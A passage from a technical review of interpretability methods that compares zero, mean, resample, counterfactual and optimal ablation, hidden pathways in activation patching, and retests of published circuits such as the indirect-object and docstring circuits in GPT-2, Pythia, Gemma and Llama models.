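With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. In the simplest case, it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. In the four-input network, adding [2, 0, 5, −3] to any activation has no effect on the hidden units, because its contributions to each unit cancel out. The vector's length is about 6.2, whereas no two natural activations are more than 1.4 apart. Replacing a class-A activation with the class-A mean moves it only 0.7 but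 changes the answer. Distance from the natural activations is therefore a poor guide to whether a replacement does harm.

The idea also applies to nonlinear computation. If later layers use only the sign of some quantity, an intervention can change its size without affecting their output, even if the new value never occurs together with the rest of the activation.

Pernicious divergence activates hidden pathways or causes what Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes, which appear only in some contexts. To illustrate a dormant change, they add a third class, C, and a context value to the network. The patched activation that relied on unit 3 still gives class A when the context value is low. At a context value of 0.9 it gives class C, which no natural activation would do at that value. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the change.

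Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If two changes inside a network cancel out before the output, they don't affect a claim about the output, but they may invalidate a claim about the layers in between. A researcher may even alter a direction on purpose to confirm that the network ignores it.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that pulls altered activations toward natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without reducing the method's accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower. The new term's target is also an average, in this case of natural activations with the intended properties. In the four-input network, the target for class A would be [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which the network classifies as B.

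### Thresholds in trained models

Grant and colleagues chose the weights of their network by hand, but trained language models can also respond in steps. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They moved the residual stream after the first layer in small increments from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. For dissimilar prompts like these, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed almost linearly.

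The halfway point on such a path is the mean of the two activations. If the jump comes before the halfway point, the model's output at the mean is close to its output on the second prompt. If the jump comes after, the output is close to that on the first. Either way, the mean can produce a definite answer, as in the four-input network. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. The main experiments used OLMo and Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

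In GPT-2 Large, the steps come from the MLP blocks. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the experiment while holding constant the outputs of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks. Fixing attention made little difference, but fixing the MLPs removed the flat stretches completely. The steps were also sharper when more layers separated the altered activation from the measurement. Steps are therefore more likely to affect an average inserted early in the network than one inserted near the output.

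Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the seven days of the week as points around a circle, so the mean over all days lies near the centre, far from the activation for any single day. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside the circle, the highest-scoring answer depended on the angle, so a mean slightly off centre could still favour one day. They recorded only the top answer at each point, so their results don't show whether the model was less certain near the centre.

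In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also measured the probabilities as they moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B along straight lines between the averages for two answers, in tasks about days, months, letters and ages. Probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer. Mean ablation does extra damage in such cases, because the model's output at the average is unlike its output on any real prompt.

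*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), a later study of the same circle, complicates this picture. It used nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven separate clusters with little between them. Altering the activation at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the output in steps, while altering it at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly.

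They also gave the model prompts with two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompts became less certain, the activations moved toward the centre of the circle. When both days were equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt gave one definite day. Moving toward the centre may therefore signal to later layers that the day is uncertain, which is roughly what an ablation should do. However, even the uncertain activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days, well short of the centre, where the overall mean lies.

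### Planted pathways in four language models

In a real model, researchers don't normally know whether a successful intervention worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding such pathways themselves to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about, say, a king.

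Each planted unit is a ReLU with a threshold slightly above the highest input it receives on any benchmark prompt, so it outputs zero on all of them and leaves the model's decisions unchanged. An intervention that pushes later activity past the threshold switches the unit on. Liu and Chen label each intervention by running it again with the planted units off. If the intervention first produced the intended answer and the answer now flips back, they count it as a wrong-mechanism success.

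They first tested whether distance from the natural activations identifies these cases. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Two more elaborate measures, including one that Grant and colleagues proposed, did well in some settings and worse than chance in others.

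The paper's own test instead forces each MLP neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when the pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only their combination was unnatural. On the three larger models, the score for these pathways fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of neuron activity helped in most of those cases, but not on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task.

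Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that push neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways.

They then applied the range test to the original models, without planted pathways, and counted how often activity outside the normal range supplied more than a typical decision margin. For standard patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, it did so in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and in none in Qwen2.5-7B.

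The exception was a restricted form of DAS that is barred from using the direction DAS normally finds or the directions in which activations vary most. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 with one high-variance direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). All of these were at the last token in layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, with one direction excluded, none of the method's 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism there and later layers may compensate when the test restricts neurons.

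The low rates don't rule out hidden pathways in general. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss pathways that run through attention.

Liu and Chen tested patching and learned-subspace interventions, not mean ablation. In the four-input network, their range test would flag the ablation of h₁ alone, because unit 3 becomes active. It would not flag replacing the whole activation with the class-A mean, because all three units then output zero, as they do on a natural class-B input. This ablation turns off the units that class A normally uses, and the network outputs B without any hidden pathway being activated.

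## Single heads and layers in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2

For the four-input network, we can list every natural activation and see why the mean fails. A trained language model has too many activations to list, but a researcher can search for a better constant than the mean and measure how much less damage it does. Li and Janson did this for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small.

### Deletion and spoofing

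Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have performed a task without the component. By "without the component" they mean that its replacement is statistically independent of the input. They call any method that meets this requirement total ablation, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation but not counterfactual ablation.

Every total ablation method deletes all the information the activation carried about the input, so if two such methods cause different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing. The replacement may fit a different input x′, so that the model responds as if it had received x′. Or it may contradict the information about x that remains in the rest of the network, which can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Using a natural activation as the replacement does not rule out the first kind of spoofing.

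A two-input classifier shows the difference between deletion and spoofing. Suppose the inputs x and x′ are equally common and the classifier relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It normally gives the correct label a probability of 1. If a replacement only deleted the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence from its normal prediction would then be ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), which equals the one bit that the component conveys. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from x′ while the classifier processes x, the correct label gets a probability of 0 and the divergence is infinite. Resample ablation does this half the time, so its average loss is also infinite.

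The loss under mean ablation depends on what the classifier outputs halfway between the two activations. If it outputs 50% there, the loss is 0.69 nats, the smallest that any constant can achieve. If it outputs 0% or 100% there, as the four-input network does, the average loss is infinite.

### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. With f(X, a) for the output on input X when a replaces the activation A, and L for the loss,

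a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(X, a), f(X, A))]

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation method can produce a smaller loss gap. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the constant a is in place, and suppose that some other method draws its replacement A′ at random. Because A′ is independent of the input, the inputs that happen to receive a particular value a are a fair sample of all inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the lowest value:

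E[L(f(X, A′), f(X, A))] = E[g(A′)] ≥ g(a*)

Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A′ is constant. The proof holds for any loss and doesn't assume that later computation is linear. It does require independence, so counterfactual ablation can in principle do less damage than the best constant.

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by stochastic gradient descent. They start from the mean and repeatedly adjust the constant to lower the loss on a small batch of prompts, keeping the network's weights fixed. The search may stop short of the optimum, so the avoidable part of the damage from mean ablation is at least as large as the improvement they find.

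### Results for 156 components

Li and Janson ablate each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on indirect object identification. They compute each mean over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. They average across sentence templates, whereas Wang and colleagues compute a separate mean for each template. Few prompts reach the last positions, where a mean could reveal which prompt it came from, so Li and Janson pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They train the optimal constants the same way, with one for each early position and one for all later positions. The mean and the trained constants therefore delete the same information, so the comparison between them is fair.

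For attention heads, the ablation replaces the vector before the head's last weight matrix maps it into the residual stream. This prevents a trained constant from writing in directions that the head could not use.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
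| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The counterfactual mean is an average over prompts whose names were replaced with unrelated ones, like the averages Wang and colleagues used. It does no better here than the ordinary task mean.

Replacing the mean with a trained constant removes two thirds of the median component's loss gap under mean ablation. The average gap falls by more, from 0.0405 to 0.0035, or 8.6% of its original size. Components with large gaps dominate the average, so the components that look most important under mean ablation must, on the whole, owe an especially large share of their apparent importance to the choice of the mean as the constant. If a paper reports that mean-ablating a head raises the loss by 0.04 nats,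 most of that increase may come from using the mean rather than from losing the head's computation.

Mean ablation distorts the ranking of components less than the sizes of their gaps. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.825 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. If the mean inflated every gap by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. Mean ablation is therefore more trustworthy for shortlisting components than for estimating how much each one contributes.

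Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, however. Its gap is close to the optimal one for the median component, but its average gap is more than eight times as large, so the two methods must disagree strongly about a minority of components. Counterfactual ablation removes less information than replacing a component's output with a constant does, so it should cause less damage from deletion. Li and Janson take its higher loss as evidence that most of the measured damage comes from spoofing.

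A counterfactual ranking also depends on whether a researcher inserts activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original, or the other way round. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the two directions for all attention heads in GPT-2 small on the same task. The rank correlation between them was 0.509 when the altered prompts contained unrelated names and 0.919 when the altered prompts only swapped the two names.

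The difference between the two measurements is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Let Y(s, t) be the output when the head has its activation from prompt t and everything that bypasses the head comes from prompt s. With x for the original prompt and x′ for the altered one, the interaction is

Y(x, x) − Y(x′, x) − Y(x, x′) + Y(x′, x′)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a head and its surroundings is zero when their effects add up, as they do when later computation is linear. Otherwise, the head's measured importance depends partly on the state of the other components. Replacing the head's output with a better constant doesn't remove this dependence, because the rest of the network still runs on the original prompt.

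### Why the mean did so much worse

The mean is the best constant if later computation is linear, its slope is independent of the activation, and the loss is squared distance. Under these conditions, the optimal and mean gaps would be equal, and the resample gap would be twice as large. The measured average gaps for optimal, mean and resample ablation are in a ratio of about 1 to 12 to 16, so at least one condition must fail badly, but the experiment doesn't show which.

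Correlated slopes could produce such a ratio even if the response were linear on every input. Suppose an activation is 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and later layers use it only on that tenth, with a slope of 1. Replacing the activation with the constant 1 then reproduces the output exactly. The mean, 0.1, is off by 0.9 on those prompts, which gives an average squared error of 0.081 over all prompts. Resampling gives 0.09. Mean ablation therefore makes the component look important even though its activation doesn't have to vary.

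The loss contributes too, since the constant that minimises this KL divergence has to match average probabilities rather than average activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a study of how to simplify trained networks, gives an approximate formula that combines the effects of the loss and the slope. For small changes to a single unit, the best constant is

c = (sum of h·a − sum of g) / (sum of h)

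The sums run over the inputs, a is the unit's activation on an input, and g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that activation. The formula reduces to the mean if g is zero on every input and h is the same on all of them.

Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the intact one, so the loss has its minimum at the original activation and g is zero. This leaves an average of the activations weighted by h. When the model chooses between two answers, h is the squared slope of the logit times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has probability 0.99. Even if the slope never changes, a prompt of the first kind therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of the second.

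The formula can be badly wrong for large changes. In the earlier example, the logit was +6 on a quarter of the inputs and −2 on the rest, and the best constant was −0.67. The formula gives −1.94, which makes the loss 0.151 nats higher than the best constant does, whereas the mean makes it only 0.053 nats higher. Replacing a whole head can be a large change, and when it is, training a constant is safer than calculating one with the formula.

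The third possible cause is curvature. The mean may fall on the wrong side of a threshold, as it does in the four-input network. Training a second set of constants to minimise squared distance between logits would remove the final softmax from the comparison, but it would not separate the effects of curvature from those of correlated slopes. The large gap is therefore strong evidence that the mean is a poor constant on this task, but only weak evidence about how nonlinear the later layers are.

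### Can the trained constant help too much?

Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may cause some spoofing. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that the model treats as "unknown", as in the four-input network.

They are also concerned that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. But they argue that a model is unlikely to contain many such mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

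This reply is less convincing for the task they tested. The IOI circuit includes backup name mover heads, which take over when the main name movers stop working, so GPT-2 small has spare capacity for this task. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are also a reason for caution, because methods that searched for an effective intervention were the most likely to exploit them. A trained constant is much less flexible than those methods, since it is the same for every prompt and can't indicate which name is correct. But it can shift later components so that they compensate better for the missing information. Some of the improvement over the mean may therefore come from this compensation rather than from avoiding harm caused by the mean. Liu and Chen's range test, which checks whether later neurons leave their normal range, could detect some of these cases.

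Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, raise an objection that applies to any constant. They study pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted, and they replace the activation of neurons that carry much of the model's true-or-false verdict. For each pair, they place the replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the pair's two activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. λ is +1 at the original activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's activation. They find that the dataset mean has a λ near 0 on average but not for every pair.

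Suppose the constant is 1.5. If a pair's activations are 4 and 0, λ is −0.25, so the replacement is close to neutral. If they are 2.2 and 1.8, λ is −2.5, well beyond the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that with zero, mean or resample ablation, the strength of the intervention is determined by the data rather than the experimenter. The same is true of a trained constant. However, λ measures strength relative to the difference within the pair, so an extreme λ doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the output. In this example, the constant moves the first pair's original activation by 2.5 and the second's by only 0.7.

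Li and Janson also propose using several constants and giving each input the one that yields the lowest loss. If a few constants are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, the component in effect sorts inputs into a few classes. Two constants would reproduce the two-input classifier exactly. Using several constants is not total ablation, because the choice of constant carries information about the input.

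Later studies often mention optimal ablation without using it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites Li and Janson when it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, but it uses zero ablation in its main experiments and mean ablation to check them. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, leaves optimal ablation for future work. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation barely distinguished one group of five heads from another, so the study used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test that switches a group off completely.

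Computing time is one likely reason, since optimal ablation requires a separate training run for each component or set of components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that exact optimal ablation takes too long on larger models.

### A feature in Gemma 2 2B

The replacement value changed how important each component appeared in GPT-2 small, and in the May 2026 forum post about a repeated-word feature in Gemma 2 2B, it changed the conclusion about which head matters. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12, then tested 2,000 synthetic sequences. Each sequence contains a random token A followed by B, a short gap and then A again, after which the model should predict B. Researchers call this behaviour induction, and it is among the best-understood behaviours of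 attention heads.

One feature was much more active on these sequences than on matched control sequences. To find out which head drives it, the experimenter ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation:

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

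After seeing the zero-ablation results, the experimenter half drafted a report that head 3 (L12H3) drives the feature. After seeing the mean-ablation results, they concluded that no head does. They suggest that zero ablation misled them because a head output of exactly zero never occurred in training, so its effect on the model was unpredictable.

This small experiment covered one layer of one model, with one size of autoencoder. The experimenter reports that the qualitative result held for three autoencoders trained from different random starting points, but warns that the percentages come from a single run. The experimenter tested only heads in layer 12. The residual stream there also contains the output of twelve earlier layers, so a head in one of those layers could be driving the feature.

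The disagreement also does not require an unpredictable reaction to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* points out that a head's output is the sum of its mean and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the varying part. If the feature responds linearly to the head, with the same slope on every sequence, the effect of removing the varying part averages to zero. The average change in the feature is then zero under mean ablation and depends only on the head's mean output under zero ablation. Head 3's results are close to this pattern, so its mean output may supply 57% of the feature's average activation. In that case, neither percentage would measure how much the varying part contributes.

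Suppose the feature's average activation is 10. The rest of the network contributes 4.3, head 3's mean output contributes 5.7, and the varying part of head 3's output adds 4 on half the sequences and subtracts 4 on the other half, so the activation is either 14 or 6. Zero ablation makes it 4.3 on every sequence, which lowers the average by 57%. Mean ablation makes it 10 on every sequence, which leaves the average unchanged, even though the activation on each sequence changes by 4 and head 3 causes all the variation between sequences.

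The experimenter suggests resample ablation as the next test and expects its result to lie between the other two. If the response were linear, the average change under resampling would also be zero, so the test would help only if the experimenter recorded the size of the change on each sequence.

The published code appears to use one mean vector per head, pooled over all token positions, so the replacement may differ from the head's average output at the position where the feature is measured. When it does, the average change can differ from zero even if the response is linear. If the response is linear, the two percentages imply that head 3's average output at the measured position supplies 57% of the feature's activation, and that the pooled mean would supply 64%.

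If head 3 signalled the repetition only at the final token, and the experimenter measured the feature there, the feature's activation should have fallen, because the pooled mean would contain little of that signal. The activation rose slightly instead, which is some evidence against this role for the head. The head could still determine how strongly the feature responds to one sequence compared with another.

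A separate mean for each position would remove this complication but create another. Every test sequence contains a repetition, so a mean taken at their final token would preserve any signal that a repetition has occurred, which is what the feature seems to detect.

In the same experiment, zero ablation and mean ablation of head 6 each reduced a different feature, which responds to words in parallel phrases, by about 30%. A linear response with a constant slope would not produce a drop this large under mean ablation, unless the pooled mean is the cause. The autoencoder is one possible source of nonlinearity. It keeps only the 100 most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero, so a modest change in the head's output can switch a feature off.

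Li and Janson found that, for the median component, zero, mean and resample ablation each give a gap three to nine times as large as the optimal constant does. The average gaps of the three methods differ from one another by less than a factor of 1.5. The post misreads these numbers as showing that the three methods differ by a factor of 3 to 10, and presents its own result as the counterpart of that finding. In the Gemma experiment, zero and mean ablation gave different signed averages, which doesn't settle whether either constant is a poor one.

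To test whether head 3 drives the feature, the experimenter could replace the head's output at the final token of each test sequence with its mean output at the final token of the control sequences, which contain no repetition. A large fall in the feature's average activation would indicate that the head conveys the repetition. To measure how much the head contributes to the differences between test sequences, the experimenter could instead use its mean over the test sequences at that token and record how much the feature's activation changes on each sequence.

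## Published circuits whose scores change with the replacement

When Li and Janson ablated the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, replacing a head's output with its mean did far more damage than replacing it with the best constant. A circuit test depends on linearity even more, because it replaces nearly every activation outside the circuit at once. Later retests of several published circuits gave very different scores when details of the ablation changed. Some of these differences in score reveal nonlinear computation, but others would occur even in a linear network.

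### Ablating many components together

The mean can be the best constant for replacing either of two components alone but a bad choice for replacing both. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, A and B. (An attention head's scores are sums of such products.) Both are −1 on the same half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, so the output is always 1. If a researcher replaces only A with a constant a, the output is aB and the expected squared error is a² + 1. This is smallest when a = 0, which is the mean of A, and the same holds for B. If the researcher replaces both with their means, the output is 0 on every input and the error is 1, whereas setting both to 1 would give no error. The output depends on A and B having the same sign, and their separate means don't preserve that relationship.

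Correlations between components can also increase the Jensen gap. Suppose later layers respond to the sum of 100 activations, each with variance σ², and the second derivative of the response is h. The second-order estimate of the gap is hσ²/2 when one component is ablated. When all 100 are ablated, σ² is replaced by the variance of their sum, which is 100σ² if the activations are uncorrelated and 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)σ² = 1,090σ² if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Activations that vary in opposite directions can cancel and reduce the gap.

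Experiments confirm that single ablations are a poor guide to joint ones. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that language models could perform a task with far fewer connections. This made some circuits small enough to test every pair of connections. In 48 runs, every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Among the strong interactions, 87% had a joint effect smaller than the sum. Two connections in series interact even in a linear network, because cutting either one breaks the path, so these results alone don't show that the models are nonlinear.

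Comparing mean ablation with resample ablation is a better test. In a linear network, many resampled runs give the same average logits as a single run with the means, if both methods use the same reference distribution. This was shown earlier for one component, but it holds for any number, so a difference means that later computation is nonlinear. The test doesn't work for accuracy, because choosing the highest logit is itself nonlinear.

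### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing every head activation outside it with an average over prompts that contained three unrelated names. They scored the circuit by its average margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This was 87% of the full model's average margin. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several variations, most of which changed the score considerably.

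The largest change in the average came from ablating edges instead of nodes. A node is a whole component, here a head, and an edge is the contribution of one component's output to another's input. Each input is a sum of these contributions, so a researcher can replace one of them without changing what the same component contributes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but ablated nodes, so their test kept some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads (which pass on information about the preceding token) to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the average score was close to 150%, which means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

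A linear network can behave the same way. Suppose head 1 outputs a signal A that affects the margin by two routes. The direct edge to the output contributes −A and the route through head 2 contributes 2A, so the full model's margin is A. If the proposed circuit contains only the route through head 2, a test on nodes still keeps the direct edge because it keeps both heads, and the score is 100%. A test on edges removes the direct edge, so the score is 200%. Senthil Kumar similarly attributes circuit margins above the full model's to the ablation removing distracting pathways.

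Keeping extra edges can also make a circuit look much better than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model must continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They scored each circuit twice, once keeping only its selected edges and once keeping every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Neither this result nor the 150% for the IOI circuit is evidence against using the mean as the replacement, since both comparisons change which connections the researcher ablates.

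The average IOI score also hides large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that few prompts scored close to 100% and some scored above 10,000%. The score is the circuit's margin divided by the full model's, so it can be very large when the full model's margin is small. If the full model's margin is 0.02 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 15,000%.

Because of these differences, the score depends on the method of averaging. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average margin by the full model's average margin, while Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to average the ratios for each prompt. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.5, or 100%. The ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

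A reviewer of the IOI paper had pointed out this difference. Wang and colleagues replied that averaging is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. That is true, but the score is a ratio, and division is not linear. The mistake resembles treating the output at the average activation as the average output. Both ways of averaging have drawbacks. In the ratio of averages, a prompt on which the circuit overshoots can offset one on which it falls short, as happens here. In the average of ratios, a few prompts with tiny denominators can dominate the result.

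The score also depends on the mix of test prompts, because prompts in which the repeated name comes first scored systematically higher than those in which it comes second.

A linear network could show all of these effects, but the effect of sample size is different. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with only about four prompts per mean, and larger samples gave higher scores. They suspect that the original sample was small by accident, because the published code divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates.

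A mean over n prompts is a compromise between resampling and the true mean. With n = 1 it is a resampled activation, and as n grows it approaches the true mean. If Σ is the covariance of the ablated activations across prompts, the covariance of the sample mean is Σ/n. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the average score differs from its value at the true mean by about

½ tr(HΣ) / n

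By this estimate, a four-prompt mean retains a quarter of the difference between resampling and the true mean. In a linear network H is zero, so the average score over many samples would be the same for every n. A systematic rise with sample size is therefore evidence that later computation is nonlinear, although a single small sample may give an unusual score by chance.

Miller and colleagues suggest that noisy estimates of the mean push the model toward particular wrong answers, whereas accurate estimates only destroy information. This explanation also requires nonlinearity, because in a linear network a push toward "Frank" would on average leave the margin between "Mary" and "John" unchanged.

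### The docstring and sports circuits

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found the docstring circuit in a small transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. The model sees the start of a Python function and its documentation, which lists the function's arguments in order, and must predict the next argument. The circuit gave the right token the highest logit on 58% of prompts when Heimersheim and Janiak resampled the heads outside it, compared with 56% for the full model.

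Miller and colleagues got very different results when they ablated edges. Accuracy dropped sharply when they also restricted each edge to the token positions that the circuit specifies, but rose sharply when they replaced the resampled values with means.

The first two changes concern which connections the test keeps. The third concerns the replacement value, but its effect on the score doesn't prove that the model is nonlinear, because the score is accuracy. Suppose the right argument's logit is 1 higher than every other candidate's, and a resampled activation adds 2 to the logit of one wrong candidate, so the model gives the wrong answer. If each of 20 wrong candidates is equally likely to get that increase, the mean activation adds 0.1 to each of them and the right argument stays ahead. Resampling lowers accuracy here even though every logit responds linearly.

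Nanda and colleagues found the sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a circuit that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays, and tested it by mean-ablating the edges outside it. Miller and colleagues report an accuracy of 33% under mean ablation, which is chance for three sports, and 0% under resampling. They explain that resampling pushes the model toward a specific wrong sport.

Resampling lowers accuracy to 0% because the replacement athlete always plays a different sport, and a linear network would show the same drop. If the replacement were drawn at random and the three sports were equally common, the sport would match a third of the time, and accuracy could again be about 33%. The 0% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that resampling removed more information than the mean did.

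The result also doesn't refute the work of Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed under both methods.

### What trained constants do for circuits

Li and Janson also applied optimal ablation to circuits, replacing the ablated activations with trained constants. Their proof still holds because a set of constants, like a single constant, doesn't depend on the prompt. On standard language tasks, they found that most of the loss under earlier ablation methods was avoidable for circuits, as it was for single components. Even counterfactual ablation gave a much higher loss than trained constants did.

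One interpretation is that mean ablation understated how much of the behaviour the circuits account for. In the example with A and B, training both constants together could set each to 1 and remove an error that comes entirely from using the means. The proof supports this interpretation because trained constants give a lower loss than the means but contain no more information about the prompt.

The other interpretation is that the constants themselves improve the circuit's performance by shifting later components in a helpful direction. This is a greater concern for circuits than for single heads, because training has many constants to adjust and may find a combination that never occurs in the intact model. Li and Janson also report that searching with trained constants produces smaller circuits with lower loss. Such circuits have an advantage when tested with trained constants, because the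 search selected them under the same conditions.

A control with random circuits would help decide between these interpretations. If random sets of edges also scored well with trained constants, much of the score would be due to the constants. Senthil Kumar ran a similar control with the adapter, which is far more flexible than a set of constants. For each of 32 combinations of task and model, the control kept as many random edges as the real circuit had and trained the adapter around them.

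| Size of the real circuit | Median accuracy, real circuit | Median accuracy, random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 edges | 0.965 | 0.001 |
| 17 to 200 edges | 0.962 | 0.250 |
| More than 200 edges | 0.969 | 0.479 |

The random edges never matched the real circuit. This suggests that training can't make an arbitrary circuit perform as well as the real one, which favours the first interpretation. But the random edges did better as their number grew, so the control matters most for large circuits. The control was also harder to pass than a test with trained constants would be, because the ablated edges carried activations from a prompt with a different answer, which pushed the model toward that answer.

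Even on the first interpretation, a low loss with trained constants shows only that the circuit carries most of the information that differs between prompts and matters for the output. The circuit might still need the constant contributions from the rest of the model to produce the behaviour.

### Checks from 2026

Circuits that work with one replacement can fail completely with another. Senthil Kumar built every circuit using counterfactual ablation. On a docstring task, the final circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had median accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00 under that method. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in the same models gave these results:

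| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The model chooses among four argument names, so random guessing would score 0.25. A score of 0.00 means that the circuit consistently ranks some wrong argument above the right one. The right answer is always the function's third argument, so a circuit that always favours the first would score zero, even without false information about any particular prompt.

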